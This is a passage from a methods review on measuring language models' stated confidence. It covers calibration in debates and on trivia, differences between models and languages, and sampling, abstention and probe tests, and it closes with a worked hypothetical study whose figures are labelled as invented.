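In 61.7 per cent of the debates between different models, both sides ended with bets of 75 or higher. Prasad and Nguyen call this a logical impossibility, but it can happen in a single debate because each side bets before seeing the other's latest speech, so they have different information. Over many debates, calibrated debaters could both be that confident in at most half, because a calibrated debater who bets at least 75 loses at most a quarter of the time, and one side loses every debate. The observed share exceeds this limit,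 though the average bet is stronger evidence.

The study cannot show whether a model's bets were higher in debates it won than in those it lost. The AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes with their own earlier verdicts, so there was no reliable record of winners.

It also cannot support the paper's suggestion that models lack the ability to assess themselves accurately. The instruction to argue one side may itself encourage high bets, much as a lawyer sounds confident in court. Models that were told the exact odds started with the right average bet, but their bets then drifted upwards. Missing information cannot explain this drift, because the correct figure was in their prompt. The cause is probably something in how the models report confidence or in the role they were given. Prompting them to consider losing cut the rise to 3 points, but because the winners are not known, we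 cannot tell whether this made the bets more informative or only more cautious.

### When the reports work well

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* warns of "learned rhetoric", but the confidence reports it analyses were unusually good. On 99 trivia questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5. Rhetoric alone cannot rank answers that well, although the models may mostly have recognised which questions were hard.

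The warning applies better to how high or low the stated confidence is. When DeepSeek Flash stated its confidence along with its answer, its ECE was 0.029. When a second request asked for the probability that the same answer was true, its ECE was 0.133, and it gave an average probability of 77.6 per cent although 90.9 per cent of the answers were right. The model was therefore well calibrated or clearly underconfident depending on the request. Rewording the second request moved the stated probability across a threshold of 80 per cent for between 4 and 9 of the 99 answers.

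The AUROCs are also not precise to three decimal places, because DeepSeek Flash made only nine errors and Claude Sonnet 5 only eight. With 90 right answers and 9 wrong ones, there are 810 comparisons between a right and a wrong answer, and each wrong answer is in 90 of them. Changing the rating of one error could therefore move the AUROC by up to 0.11.

Grading mattered just as much, because a correct, confident answer that is marked wrong looks like overconfidence. The automatic grader first marked 14 of DeepSeek Flash's answers as wrong, but a check by hand found that four of them were right. Researchers should therefore check confident errors by hand before reporting them.

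### Comparing models, languages and people

Differences in reporting habit can easily pass for differences in uncertainty. Suppose model $m$ turns its internal signal $s$ into a stated figure using $c = a_m + b_m s$, where $a_m$ and $b_m$ describe its habit. The difference between two models' average reports is

$$\bar c_1 - \bar c_2 = (a_1 - a_2) + (b_1\bar s_1 - b_2\bar s_2)$$

If two models both have an average signal of 60, and one reports its signal unchanged while the other states $30 + 0.7s$, their average stated confidences are 60 and 72. The 12-point difference comes entirely from their reporting habits. Comparing two sets of questions within one model is safer. If the model states $a + bs$ for both sets, $a$ cancels and the difference is $b(\bar s_1 - \bar s_2)$. Comparing AUROCs also helps, because a positive $b$ leaves the order of the answers unchanged, but it stops helping once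 saturation gives most answers the same stated confidence.

In one test by Michael and colleagues, every model rated the same supplied answers, of which 52 per cent were right. Average confidence ranged from 54 per cent for OpenAI's o3 to 96 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 may have failed to detect the wrong answers, or it may have detected many of them and still given high figures. The prompt also presented the answers as each model's own, which can raise confidence by itself, as the experiment with answers in the user's and the assistant's messages showed.

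Stated confidence can even rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Claude Fable 5 matched 94 per cent of the texts to their authors correctly and stated 67 per cent confidence, while DeepSeek V4 matched 23 per cent and stated 88 per cent. There were only three texts, so the result is weak evidence about the models in general, but it illustrates why lower stated confidence doesn't mean a model is less capable or less certain.

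The same difficulty affects comparisons of base and tuned models. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities in 30 models and found an average correlation of only 0.135 on individual questions. Stated confidence was less well calibrated in tuned models than in base models (an ECE of 0.287 against 0.191), but its correlation with token probability was, if anything, slightly higher (0.172 against 0.118, p = 0.054). The prompts for base models contained two worked examples, while those for tuned models contained written instructions, so the prompts may account for some of these differences.

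Prompts can also change how a single model states its confidence. Zhang and colleagues found that cues expressing an attitude, such as approval, raised stated confidence without bringing it closer to the token probabilities. A researcher who compared average stated confidence before and after such a cue might think the model had become surer of its answers.

The confidence GPT-4o expresses also varies with the language it answers in. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, asked it the same 7,494 questions in five languages and requested an expression of certainty with each answer. In Japanese, 59 per cent of the expressions were weak, such as "I think", compared with about 4 per cent in English. In Mandarin, 80 per cent were strong, compared with 42 per cent in English. Yet GPT-4o was about as accurate in Japanese, where it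 hedged most (77 per cent), as in Mandarin, where it asserted most (76 per cent). These patterns match how speakers of the languages tend to write.

Even conclusions about what stated confidence communicates need care, because readers adjust their interpretation of hedges to the language. Rathi and colleagues found that bilingual readers were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on the equivalent answer in English. Counting hedges would therefore overstate how much caution the Japanese answers convey.

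Habits of expression may not explain every difference in stated confidence between languages. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that instruction tuning made models overconfident in languages with little training text, without making them more accurate. A study needs token probabilities or repeated answers in each language to separate a change in a model's predictions from a change in how it expresses confidence.

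Comparisons with people are also hard to interpret because a wide spread in stated confidence can have more than one cause. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their chance of winning at 65 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 35 points, whereas the models' opening bets had a standard deviation of 8 points. They suggest that people adjust their odds more to the context. The spread could also arise because people use a percentage scale differently. A group of modest and boastful debaters would give widely varying figures even if none of them adjusted to the context. Asking each person to bet on several debates would separate the two explanations.

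### What each level of access allows

Researchers can look for unexpressed uncertainty using only a model's text. They can ask the same question repeatedly, let the model skip questions after telling it the penalty for errors, and ask it to rate one fixed answer under several prompts. If a model always states a confidence of 95 but its samples disagree mostly on the questions it gets wrong, it has uncertainty that it isn't stating. Agreement between the samples would be much less informative. In the study of DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, all three extra samples repeated the wrong answer for four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight.

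Researchers can also use token probabilities to measure how likely a model was to give its answer and each possible rating, which is especially useful for a saturated model. However, these probabilities are not always available. Michael and colleagues could use them for three of their 11 models, and for one of those, GPT-4o, they saw only the five most likely tokens. They also found that, with reasoning prompts, once a model has written "the answer should be C", the token "C" becomes very likely whatever doubts came before, so its probability at that point reveals little about those doubts.

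Full access to activations lets researchers run probes, interventions and fine-tuning tests, along with the controls these need. It also makes it easier to find high correlations that mean little. Ghosh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.086 between stated confidence and their probes when they pooled all their data, and 0.83 after they calibrated each measure separately for every model and question set. Most of that rise reflects differences in difficulty between the sets. Calibration moves both measures towards the accuracy in each set, so both are lower on harder sets even if they differ on every question within a set. Researchers should therefore compare the measures within each set before pooling the data.

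### Reading four measurements together

The table below shows what different combinations of results suggest. "Yes" means that a measurement separates right answers from wrong ones on new questions. For choices, this means that the model chooses to pass more often on questions it would get wrong. For a probe, it means that the probe separates right from wrong answers better than a baseline that sees only the question.

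| Report | Sampling | Choice | Probe | Explanation favoured | Still ambiguous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unexpressed uncertainty that affects choices | No |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | Unexpressed uncertainty that affects neither reports nor choices | Partly: it may not count as doubt |
| No | Yes | No | No | Unexpressed uncertainty that the probe missed | Partly: samples may vary only on hard questions |
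| No | No | Yes | No | Unexpressed uncertainty that the other tests missed | Partly: the model may just pass on hard topics |
| No | No | No | Yes | A signal that never reaches the output, or a pattern the probe learned from its labels | Yes |
| No | No | No | No | Absent uncertainty, or a signal that every test missed | Yes |
| Yes, but figures too high | Yes | Yes | Yes | Expressed uncertainty with inflated figures | No |
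| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Expressed uncertainty about errors that the model repeats | No |
| Weakly, but predicts passes well | Yes | Weakly | Yes | A report of commitment more than of correctness | Yes: it may be a stable misjudgement |

Four failures to find a signal are better evidence of absence than a failed calibration prompt, but how much better depends on whether the tests miss the same things. After a failed prompt, the earlier example gave a probability of 0.45 that uncertainty was absent. Suppose sampling, choice and probe each detect a real signal 80 per cent of the time and give a false alarm 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, three negative results raise the probability of absence to

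$$\frac{0.45 \times 0.9^3}{0.45 \times 0.9^3 + 0.55 \times 0.2^3} \approx 0.99$$

If the tests always succeed or fail together, they count as a single test, and the probability rises only to 0.79. Real tests are partly correlated. For example, sampling and choice could both easily miss a widespread misconception.

The yes-or-no entries should come from AUROCs with confidence intervals, not from a cut-off on confidence. Ghosh and colleagues used such a cut-off and counted nine cases of high stated confidence and low agreement, all from one model on one set of questions.

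### A study from question to conclusion

Suppose a team wants to know whether an open-weight chat model has uncertainty about its answers on medicines that it does not state. The model rates nearly every answer 95. (All the results here are invented.)

The team gathers 3,000 questions with known answers. It uses 1,500 to train a probe, 500 to choose the layer and 1,000 for testing. If the model gets 70 per cent right, the test set has 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones. For a rating that carries no information, the standard error of the AUROC is about

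$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_0 + 1}{12\,n_1 n_0}} = \sqrt{\frac{1001}{12 \times 700 \times 300}} \approx 0.02$$

and somewhat less if many ratings tie. An AUROC between 0.46 and 0.54 is therefore compatible with chance. With 90 right answers and 9 wrong ones, the standard error would be about 0.10.

The team uses a plain prompt to get one answer to each question, then grades it. People check a sample of the answers marked right as well as those marked wrong, because checking only the apparent errors can only raise the measured accuracy. The answers then stay fixed so that the calibration prompt cannot change them. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, instructions about uncertainty consistently made agents worse at their tasks.

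In separate requests, the model rates each fixed answer under a plain prompt, a calibration prompt and a control that tells it to state 50 every time. Before seeing any results, the team registers that it will report no effect only if the 95 per cent interval for the change in average confidence lies within 2 points of zero and the interval for the change in AUROC lies within 0.03 of zero. Without such limits, a small study could easily miss a large effect and report that there was none.

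| Measurement | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Average confidence, plain prompt | 95.6 |
| Average confidence, calibration prompt | 95.3 (change −0.3, interval −0.7 to 0.1) |
| AUROC of ratings, both prompts | 0.52 (change 0.00, interval −0.02 to 0.02) |
| Control: states 50 as told | 99% of answers |
| AUROC of ratings averaged over their probabilities | 0.63 |
| AUROC of sampling agreement | 0.74 |
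| Passes when an error costs 2 points | 45% of wrong answers, 15% of right ones |
| AUROC of probe and of question-only baseline | 0.77 and 0.69 |

By the registered definition, the calibration prompt had no effect. The control rules out a general inability to follow instructions about the rating. The other measurements all separate right answers from wrong ones, which favours unexpressed uncertainty that affects choices over absent uncertainty. Some of this difference also appears in the probabilities of the possible ratings, but not in the printed ratings.

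Because the baseline reaches an AUROC of 0.69, much of the probe's success may come from recognising hard questions. The team has not compared right and wrong answers to the same question, so it cannot claim that the model doubts particular answers.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) is a useful example of wording because it treats stated confidence as a behavioural signal and not as a measure of the model's internal certainty. The paper also calls stated confidence independent of its other signal, the length of the model's explanations. This is less convincing, since one writing habit could affect both.

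With all these results, the team could write: "The model's ratings did not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, with or without our calibration prompt. Its repeated answers and its choices did, so it has information about its likely errors that its ratings do not express. Much of this information may be about how difficult the question is."

If the team had only the ratings, it could conclude much less: "With the answers fixed, our calibration prompt did not meaningfully change the model's confidence ratings or make the ratings better at predicting errors. Users should not rely on these ratings to find wrong answers. The result does not show whether the model has uncertainty that it does not state."

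If sampling, choices and the probe had also failed to separate right answers from wrong ones, the team could add, "We found no internal signal of likely errors with these three tests. They would probably have detected a strong signal but could have missed a weak one."
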